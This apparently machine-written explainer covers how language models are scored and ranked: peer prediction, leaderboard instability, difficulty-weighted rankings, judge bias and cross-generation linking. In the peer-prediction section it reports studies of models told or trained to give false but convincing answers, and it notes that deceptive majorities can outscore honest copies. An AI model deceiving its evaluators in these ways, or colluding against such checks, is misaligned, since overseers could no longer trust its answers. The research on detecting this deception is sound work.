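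In practice the answers are several hundred words long, and the reward covers the whole text. The predictor first reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers and can learn from them how the two usually differ. It then calculates the probability of the target's exact words. Most of those words are reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score far more than the final answer does.

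### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else answers honestly, no participant can expect to gain by misreporting. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward. This is because altering an answer can destroy information about what the others will say but cannot add any.

The proof assumes that all participants and predictors share a prior, meaning that they hold the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Models trained on different data will not meet this condition exactly. A second theorem drops it, provided the members' beliefs are independent draws from one population and the group is large. With n participants and m predictors, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if

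m and n are both at least (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I₀ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, L₀ limits how far the members' beliefs can differ, ε is the gain from lying that the theorem still allows, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If I₀ = L₀ = 1, two members' probabilities for an answer never differ by more than a factor of 2.7. With these values, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many predictors. For free text of about a thousand characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the experiments used only a handful of models, so the theorem does not guarantee their results.

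Both theorems are about reporting beliefs honestly, and an honest belief can be wrong. If two participants sincerely believe that 17 × 24 is 398, their answers predict each other well. Suppose the predictor gives 398 a probability of 0.02 at first, 0.50 after reading the same answer from another participant, and 0.01 after reading 408. With the other probabilities as in the table, each mistaken participant scores about +1.15 on average, and the only correct participant scores −0.69.

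Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can, in principle, help predict other participants' mistakes, as a good student often knows where classmates will go wrong. The predictor could learn such a pattern from the three earlier questions. For that to help the correct answer score well here, a small model would have to infer from that answer which mistake the others had made.

### Small predictors and models told to lie

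The main experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. To test resistance to deception, Qiu and colleagues instructed some copies of one model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. The predictors had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. As a baseline, the same small models acted as ordinary judges and scored answers from 1 to 10.

The researchers report that ordinary judges did worse than guessing at telling honest from deceptive answers when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the gap exceeded a factor of 100. Their explanation is that a predictor that can solve the problem gains little from the source's answer. A predictor that can't solve it has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a false one hurts it more.

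Peer prediction also worked as a training signal. After fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, the researchers trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. Three of the four participants that supplied the answers to be scored were honest. Using a predictor with 135 million parameters restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter judge.

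Model size is only a stand-in for capability, and the study did not measure the capability gap as a difference in accuracy. In the main deception tests, only the pairing of Gemma 2 27B with the 135-million-parameter predictor had a size ratio above 100. The baseline was also weak because the judges had to return a number with no reasoning. Giving them up to six worked examples did not change the comparison much.

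A larger gap did not consistently help either. In another test, two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B answered each question, one honestly and one deceptively. The table shows how often the honest copy scored higher.

| Predictor | Participants' size relative to the predictor | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 19 times | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 14 times | 80.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5 times | 76.9% |
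| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2 times | 44.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Same | 74.1% |

Small predictors did well and the 7B predictor was nearly as good, but the 3B predictor did worse than chance and favoured the liar. Choosing a predictor by size alone could have led to using the 3B one.

Real models may deceive without a prompt telling them to, so Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, a model that had become misleading through training on human feedback, and found the same trend. They also checked whether the method merely rewards answers that resemble the majority's. It still worked with three honest and three deceptive models from different families.

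A dishonest majority remains a problem. With four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7B predictor, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were unclear when three were. The researchers acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion. Models that share a mistake can produce the same effect without colluding.

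### Honest answers and correct answers

For ranking models, correctness matters more than resistance to deliberate lies. Qiu and colleagues measured how scores correlated with the correctness of individual answers, using participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
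| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction with a 0.5B predictor did slightly better than an ordinary 3B judge, but the 7B judge did best. With 3B and 7B predictors, peer prediction tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

The researchers reply that correlations between a continuous score and a yes/no label are always low, but this can explain only part of the result. If half the answers were right, a score with a bell-shaped distribution that separated right from wrong perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the label. Using a yes/no label also cannot turn a positive correlation negative.

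They also compared average scores with average accuracy in each subject area. The correlation was 0.50 overall, 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Popular misconceptions might explain the negative correlation, since models that share one will predict each other's answers well, but the study did not test this. Larger models usually scored higher. With a 7B predictor, Llama 3.1 405B tended to outscore the 70B version, which tended to outscore the 8B version. Average scores can evidently rank models sensibly even when scores for individual answers are unreliable.

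The scores depend on which other models take part and are not percentages of correct answers, so they cannot show whether a model's accuracy has been underestimated. Qiu and colleagues respond that developers mostly need to know whether a new version is better than the last one, and that many such comparisons could produce Elo ratings. They recommend choosing a predictor by trying several on a small set of tasks with true labels and keeping the best. Calculating a score requires no labels, but without that check an operator would not know whether a high score was a good sign.

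## How the set of compared models changes the ratings

Peer-prediction scores and Elo ratings both depend on which models take part. A rating of 1400 describes how a model did against a particular pool of opponents under a particular judge. A different pool can give the model a different rating even if its answers stay the same. This makes it hard to compare models across generations, because the oldest and newest models on a leaderboard may never have been compared directly. The gap between their ratings then depends on which other models link them through a chain of comparisons.

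### Distances depend on the models in between

Take again the judge that gives the wrong verdict in 20% of comparisons, whichever models it compares. Under this judge, a model that deserves to win a share w of its comparisons wins 0.2 + 0.6w of them, so on the Elo scale

measured gap = 400 × log₁₀[(0.2 + 0.6w) / (0.8 − 0.6w)]

A true lead of 200 points appears as 112, and a true lead of 400 appears as 187. No single pairing can show a lead of more than 241 points.

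The judge's errors shrink one large gap more than two small ones that cover the same distance. If a third model lies halfway along the 400-point gap, the judge's ratings put each 200-point half at 112 points, for a total of 224. The table shows the measured distance from an old model to a new one when the judge compares only neighbouring models.

| True step between neighbours | True distance of 400 | True distance of 800 |
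|---|---|---|
| 800 | – | 234 |
| 400 | 187 | 373 |
| 200 | 224 | 448 |
| 100 | 236 | 472 |

As the steps get smaller, the total approaches 60% of the true distance, because this judge's compression factor, p + q − 1, is 0.6. The same progress can therefore look larger when developers release many slightly better models than when they release one much better model.

Most leaderboards also compare models that are not neighbours, and the Bradley–Terry ratings are then a compromise among the pairwise results. With three models spaced 200 points apart and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the outer two are rated 201 points apart. Removing the middle model lowers this to 187, even though the verdicts between the outer two are unchanged. With five equally good models in the middle instead of one, the gap would be about 215.

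An evaluator who knew that the error rate was always 20% could include it in the formula and recover the full 400 points in every case. But a real judge's error rate probably varies from pair to pair.

### How a third model can change the order

If a judge errs equally often on every pair of models, and every pair is compared equally often, the ratings still rank the models correctly given enough comparisons. When no single set of ratings fits all the results, the ranking can depend on which models are in the pool. Suppose a judge prefers model A to B in 52 of 100 comparisons, A to C in 60 and B to C in 70. A ranks first if the pool contains only A and B, but with C included, the fitted ratings put B first because B has 118 wins out of 200 and A has 112.

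A weak judge could produce this pattern if B is an improved version of C. The judge might easily detect B's improvements over C but be unable to check the details that make A better than B. It would then overrate B relative to C, and including C in the comparison would raise B's rating above A's.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by how many others each voter ranks below them. The Bradley–Terry model in effect follows the same rule, so a language model's rank depends on which other models are in the comparison.

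### Removing models from real leaderboards

To see how much the pool matters in practice, Fleisig and colleagues recomputed a ranking of 55 models from more than 100,000 human votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They left out one model family at a time and compared the order of the remaining models with their order when votes involving that family were included. They omitted the family from both rankings so that no model could move up merely because a rival had been removed.

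Including a family of models moved other models by at most one to four places, depending on the family. Claude models had the largest effect, probably because the strongest of them had taken part in 14,000 comparisons, against 10,000 for the next most frequent model. Some models ranked higher when the rest of their family was included. Claude 3 Sonnet and a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B each rose two places.

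Removing a family also removes data, which can change a ranking by chance. As a control, the researchers removed equal numbers of random comparisons, which explained some but not all of the movement. The ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families raised some models by more than random removals could.

The researchers also removed single models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's presence raised six others by one to three places. For 38% of models, including or removing one other model produced a larger gain than any of the random removals. But this control used only five random trials, so a removal with no special effect could beat all five about one time in six, and each model had many removals that could do this. The 38% may therefore overstate how often the pool matters.

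In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) removed one model and all its comparisons from each of several datasets. They chose the model whose removal their method predicted would disturb the ranking most. People supplied the verdicts in four of the five datasets below. The fifth, Chatbot Arena LLM Judges, appears from its name to contain verdicts by language models.

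| Set of comparisons | Share of comparisons removed | Models that moved | Largest move (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 55k | 6.2% | 28 | 10 |
| Chatbot Arena LLM Judges | 6.2% | 25 | 5 |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 |
| MT-Bench | 30.3% | 0 | 0 |

The largest change occurred in a set with 64 models and 57,477 votes. There, 28 models changed rank, but the fall in rank agreement implies that only about 29 of the roughly 1,950 remaining pairs of models changed order, and many of those pairs were probably nearly equal. MT-Bench lost almost a third of its comparisons and its order did not change, which suggests that a few clearly different models can keep their order even when much of the data changes.

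These are deliberately extreme cases, and the figures do not separate the effect of the missing model from that of having fewer comparisons. They also do not show what would happen in a peer evaluation, where removing a model also removes its verdicts. If one of twelve judges scores a full point lower than the others and is removed, the scores of the remaining models rise by about 0.09 points, although none of them has improved.

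### Old ratings and new prompts

Retiring a model causes another problem if the prompts change later. The Bradley–Terry model gives each model one rating, as though its strength relative to the others never changed. But a model may be better at the questions people asked last year than at the ones they ask now.

Suppose an old model beats its rival 57% of the time on general questions, which gives it a lead of 50 rating points, and the leaderboard then retires it. Users start asking more programming questions, on which the old model would trail the rival by 100 points. Because the leaderboard has no new comparisons between the two, the old model may keep its lead. If the mix of questions had stayed the same, retiring the model would only have stopped its rating from becoming more precise.

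In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 243 public models on Chatbot Arena and found that the operators had silently removed 205, although their official list of retired models had only 47. Of those 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. The researchers conclude that such removals can violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and make the ratings less reliable. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models. The Arena's operators have published a response disputing the criticisms.

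People judge the Arena's comparisons, so the results show how a changing pool of models affects ratings but not how often language model judges would cause the same distortion. If a retired model is still available, an operator using model judges can run it on new prompts and have the judge compare its answers with those of newer models, without waiting for people to vote.

### Why extra copies of weak models changed little

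Some ranking methods are designed so that each model's score depends on the other models in the pool. In *EIP*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose one that gives more credit for difficult questions and estimates difficulty from which models fail them. They tested it on 30 models and 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. They marked answers against answer keys, so no language model acted as a judge.

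Empirical Interaction Propagation, or EIP, repeatedly updates two kinds of score:

- A model earns credit for every question it solves. The credit is the question's difficulty divided by the number of models that solved it.
- A question gains difficulty from every model that fails it. The amount is the model's score divided by the number of questions that the model failed.

The method also mixes in a small equal share for every model and question, which ensures that the updates settle on one result.

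Zhang and colleagues added two copies of each of the ten weakest models to test whether weak models could distort the ranking. This enlarged the pool from 30 models to 50. Among the original models, the top 20 kept their places and the bottom ten moved by at most two.

The method limits how much difficulty a weak model can add to any one question. GPT-4o scored 88.3 and failed 7,308 questions, while Llama 3.2 1B scored 15.4 and failed 31,967, so each GPT-4o failure added about 25 times as much difficulty as each Llama 3.2 1B failure. On one question that 15 models failed, GPT-4o accounted for 33% of the difficulty and the seven weakest models together accounted for 19%.

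The copies' effects also largely cancel out. Weak models fail most questions, so their copies raise the difficulty of most questions by similar amounts. The few questions they solve are usually easy. More solvers then share the credit for those questions, but nearly all the leading models lose about the same amount of credit.

The result is less impressive when compared with plain accuracy, which would not have changed at all because a model's share of correct answers does not depend on which other models are tested. The ranking can also stay the same while the gaps between models' scores change. Still, the experiment shows that EIP can account for difficulty without making the ranking depend much on how many weak models are included.

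Two further tests resemble the arrival of a new generation of models. Zhang and colleagues added an imaginary model that answered between 80% and 99% of the questions correctly, and no original model moved more than two places. They also removed 15 of the 30 models at random, repeating this 50 times. The order of the remaining models had an average correlation of 0.993 with their original order.

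A pool of similar models was much less useful than the full pool for estimating question difficulty. With only large models, the method classed 58% of the questions as overly easy. With only small or only medium-sized models, it classed more than 30% as impossible. With the full pool, these shares were below 3%. Keeping some older models on a leaderboard can therefore help separate easy questions from moderately difficult ones, even when nobody is interested in the older models' ratings.

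### When the judge sees other answers

When a judge sees several answers together, the pool of models can affect the verdicts as well as the calculation that turns results into ratings. In the study of twelve models that graded one another, each judge saw all the answers to a question side by side. An average answer might look worse next to an excellent one, or a judge might notice a mistake because another answer avoids it.

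In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) tested whether other people's statements could change the rating of an answer. Four small open models each answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, then answered again after reading statements attributed to six named people. The researchers had scripted the statements so that all six supported the correct answer, all six supported the same wrong answer, or three supported each.

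The judges rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once on its own and once with the six statements shown. Since the answer was identical, any systematic difference had to come from the statements. The judges were the four models that wrote the answers, plus GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini on TruthfulQA.

On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B rated answers higher beside correct statements and lower beside wrong ones. According to the fitted model, an answer with a 50% chance of being rated 4 or 5 on its own would have a 65% chance beside correct statements and a 35% chance beside wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and both GPT models shifted in the opposite direction, while Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. On the other two benchmarks, Qwen shifted in the same direction as Mistral. Excluding ratings of answers from the judge's own family did not reverse the shift for any of the four open judges.

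The direction does not show whether a judge was persuaded, because the analysis recorded whether the statements were correct, not whether they agreed with the answer being rated. Correct statements could help a judge recognise a good answer or make an incomplete one look worse.

The four open judges were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when they had no reference answer. Without one, they gave correct answers an average rating of 3.91 and wrong answers 2.32. When they could see the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. A judge that has trouble telling correct answers from wrong ones may be more easily influenced by the surrounding text, though the experiment did not test this.

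The six statements were scripted opinions, not complete answers by rival models, and the judge did not have to rate them. The experiment therefore shows that surrounding text can change a verdict, but it does not measure how much a leaderboard would change when a new model joins. A direct test would have the same judge grade a fixed set of answers alone, beside weaker answers, and beside stronger ones.

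### Separating the effect of the pool from ordinary variation

Such a test would need several runs, because a judge can change its verdicts even when nothing else changes. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, report that three passes by the same judge over identical replies from a Tamil-language chatbot gave scores of 46, 49 and 52 on a 100-item set. One repeat changed 13 verdicts, all on borderline replies.

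If each of 13 changed verdicts is equally likely to go either way, the difference between two passes has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. With one pass in each pool, a difference between the pools of less than about 7 points could easily be due to chance. Averaging three passes per pool would lower this threshold to about 4 points, if the passes vary independently.

Kumaresan and colleagues compare versions of their chatbot only within one pool, and treat differences of a few points as unresolved. For example, in a pool with the final version, one earlier version gave 24 usable replies to 50 prompts, by the majority of three passes. In another pool, it and two other versions averaged between 21.0 and 22.3 on the same prompts. The drop of about two or three replies could come from the change of pool, from ordinary variation, or from the switch between a majority verdict and an average.

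An operator can avoid this uncertainty by having the judge grade each answer alone. In pairwise judging, the operator can show the judge only the two answers being compared. The pool can then still affect the fitted ratings, but not the individual verdicts.

### Keeping the judge, questions or opponents fixed

Putting old and new models on one scale requires keeping something constant, and the simplest choice is the judge. This prevents a new judge's severity from looking like a change in the models. But the same judge's error rates can still change, because it may treat newer models' answers differently, as when a judge from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models in mathematics. A company can also change or withdraw the model behind a commercial service, so the operator needs to record the exact version.

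Fixed questions remove differences in difficulty between tests, and a small selection may be enough for a rough ranking. Zhang and colleagues chose 180 questions across the range of difficulty. The resulting ranking of the 30 models had a correlation of 0.89 with the full ranking, but a typical model moved by about three places. With 1,780 questions, the correlation was 0.97 and the average move was 1.4 places, so even the larger set could put closely ranked models in the wrong order.

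Fixed questions also become less useful as models improve or see them in training. In the simplest form of item response theory, with equally difficult questions, a model's estimated ability relative to the questions is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its correct answers to its wrong ones. Going from 50 to 51 correct answers out of 100 raises the estimate by 0.04, but going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70, so a single lucky answer can look like a large advance. A model that answers everything correctly has no finite estimate.

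An operator can also compare every new model with the same set of opponents, so that a model's win rate does not depend on which other new models have entered. However, once a model beats all of these opponents almost every time, the results no longer show how much better it is.

### Replacing the judge

If the old judge is no longer good enough, the operator can have the new judge regrade older models' saved answers, so that all the scores come from the same judge. This requires keeping the answers and paying to grade them again, and published scores will change.

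Regrading only one old model is not enough to convert old scores to the new judge's scale. Suppose the old judge has p = q = 0.8 and the new one has p = q = 0.9. A model with a true score of 30% falls from 38% to 34% under the new judge, while a model with a true score of 60% rises from 56% to 58%. Subtracting 4 points from every old score would give the right result for the weaker model but lower the stronger one to 52%. If the operator regrades both models, they can calculate a straight line that converts one judge's scores into the other's, as long as each judge's error rates are the same for every model.

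Regrading all the models with one better judge does not make the judge's errors equal across models. The judge may still be too weak to grade the newest model accurately. Regrading can also add errors to the older scores, since retraining judges on recent answers sometimes made them less accurate on earlier ones.

### Linking two tests that share some models

Item response theory can connect two tests if some models have taken both or if the tests share some questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) connects benchmarks this way. A simple case, in which the questions within each test are equally difficult, shows how it works.

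1. An older model answers 80% of the old test correctly. Its ability is therefore ln(80/20) = 1.39 units above the difficulty of that test.
2. The same model answers 30% of the new test correctly, which puts it 0.85 units below the difficulty of the new test. The new test is therefore 2.23 units harder.
3. A new model takes only the new test and answers 70% correctly. Its ability is 0.85 units above the new test and so 3.08 units above the old one.
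4. The formula predicts that the new model would answer about 96% of the old test correctly.

The two models are now on one scale, 1.69 units apart, although the new model never took the old test. But the result depends heavily on the model that connects the tests. If it had been trained on some of the old questions and scored 90% instead of 80%, the new test would seem 3.04 units harder than the old one. Every model that took only the new test would then be rated 0.81 units higher on the old scale. Using several models from different developers makes such a mistake less likely, though they may all have been trained on the same questions.

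Linking does not remove a judge's errors either. If a judge with p = q = 0.8 graded both tests, the new model would score 62% on the new test instead of 70%, and the older model 38% instead of 30%. Their measured difference would be 0.98 units instead of 1.69. Linking would put the two tests on the same scale, but the judge's errors would still compress that scale.

### When every anchor is too weak

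All these methods become less reliable when the anchors are much weaker than the new models. Suppose two anchor models are truly 200 Elo points apart and the judge errs in 10% of comparisons. The measured gap is then 154 points, so the operator multiplies every measured gap by 1.3 to restore the known one. The table shows how this scaling affects the ratings of new models that the judge compares only with the stronger anchor.

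| True lead over the anchor | Measured lead | Lead after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 154 | 200 |
| 400 | 272 | 354 |
| 600 | 339 | 441 |
| 800 | 367 | 477 |

The correction works at 200 points, where the operator calculated it, but the error grows with distance. The two best new models are truly 200 points apart, but only about 37 points apart after rescaling. A single anchor would be worse, because it fixes the starting point of the scale but does not show how much the scale is compressed.

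Even with a perfect judge, the rating gap between two models is harder to estimate when it is large. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about 11 points for two equal models and about 55 for models 800 points apart. At 800 points, the weaker model wins only about ten times, so the estimate depends on those few results.

Comparing the two best models directly would recover the 200-point gap between them, but their distance from the old anchor would still be too small unless there were models in between. An operator can therefore keep some models from each generation in the pool and add new anchors before the leading models get too far ahead of the old ones. In the example, a chain of models 200 points apart would give the correct total gap after rescaling, though random errors would add up along the chain.

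Adding intermediate models to the comparison cannot correct a judge that consistently misses what makes the newest models better. The judge might rate every older anchor model accurately and still reject the new models' correct answers. The anchor results would look normal, so the operator would need true labels for some of the new models' answers to find the error.
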